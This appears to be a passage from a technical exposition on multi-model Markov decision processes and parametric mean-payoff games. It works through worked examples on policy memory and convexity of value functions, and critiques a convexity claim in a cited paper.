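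| First state | Action in D | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A | risky | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| B | safe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | risky | 8 | 4 | 12 |

With equal weights, the best policy in D is to play safe after A and take the risk after B, which gives an average sum of 13.5. A policy that ignores the route can reach at most 13. The route matters because it is evidence about which model is true. Under the nominal model, A never leads to D, so a planner who reaches D from A knows that the worst-case model is true.

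Grand-Clément gives the general result for a planner who takes a weighted average of the returns in several models. If the models share the same transition probabilities, the achievable returns form a polytope, as they do for two objectives, and the planner needs no memory. If the transition probabilities differ, the achievable returns form a convex set when policies may use memory, but policies without memory may reach only part of it.

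Consider an example with two models and γ = 1/2. Action a is worth 1 and ends the process in model 1, but does nothing in model 2. Action b is worth 4 and ends the process in model 2, but does nothing in model 1. With equal weights, the best policy without memory always takes b, for an average return of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A policy that takes b once and switches to a if the process continues does better, with returns of 1/2 in model 1 and 4 in model 2, for an average of 2.25.

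When the models share the same transition probabilities, the weights act like a belief about which model is true that never changes, as in White and Kim's translation. When the transition probabilities differ, each transition changes that belief. According to Grand-Clément, maximising the average return of just two such models is NP-hard, so finding an optimal policy can be intractable even for a single weight.

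The best total is still convex in the weights, since each policy's average return is linear in them. With a finite horizon, it also has finitely many straight pieces, because there are finitely many deterministic policies, even counting those that use memory. With an infinite horizon, there are infinitely many such policies, and the theorem guarantees that the set of achievable returns is convex but not that it is a polytope.

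### A second player

In a mean-payoff game, two players take turns moving a token along the edges of a graph. Each edge has a payment to the first player, who tries to maximize the long-run average payment while the second tries to minimize it. Both players have optimal strategies that fix one move at each position. Under such a pair of strategies, the token ends up repeating a single cycle forever, so the average payment varies along a straight line with any parameter that enters the payments linearly.

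If the first player's strategy is fixed, the second player picks the lowest line at each weight, which gives a concave function. The value of the game at each weight is the highest of these concave functions. Because each player has finitely many strategies, the value has finitely many straight pieces, but it need not be convex.

Suppose a firm's owner chooses between two contracts. Under contract A, a rival decides whether output V and cost C per period are (3, 0) or (4, 1). Contract B always gives (3.25, 0.5). The rival minimises V − λC, so A is worth the smaller of 3 and 4 − λ.

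| Weight | Best contract | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | B | 3.25 − 0.5λ | 0.5 |
| 1/2 to 1 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 1 to 3/2 | A | 4 − λ | 1 |
| above 3/2 | B | 3.25 − 0.5λ | 0.5 |

Several earlier results fail here. The value at λ = 1 is 3, which is more than 2.75, the average of the values at 1/2 and 3/2, so the function is not convex. Raising λ past 1 increases the cost, because the rival reacts to the weight. Contract B stops being optimal at 1/2 and becomes optimal again at 3/2. The Eisner–Severance method would find B at λ = 0 and at λ = 2, give B as the best contract for the whole range, and miss contract A.

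*Tropical linear-fractional programming and parametric mean payoff games* (2011) bounds the number of pieces when the parameter appears only on moves out of one position. A cycle passes that position at most once, so a cycle of k rounds gives a line with slope 0 or 1/k. If no cycle has more than K rounds, there are at most K + 1 possible slopes. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the value is convex or concave, so each slope occurs on at most one piece and there are at most K + 1 pieces. In the full game a slope can recur, so the number of possible slopes no longer limits the number of pieces.

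*Tropical Bi-Objective Pseudolinear Optimization as Parametric Mean-Payoff Games* (Hassan, Aminu and Muhammad, 2026) studies games whose two parameters are upper bounds on two scheduling objectives. It proves that the value is continuous and piecewise linear in both parameters, but it also claims, falsely, that the achievable bounds form a convex region. Suppose a scheduler wants each of two tasks to start as early as possible, but at least one of them must not start before time 0. Start times of (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are allowed, but their midpoint (−½, −½) is not. The proof requires every cycle available to the first player to have a non-negative average, although one such cycle is enough.
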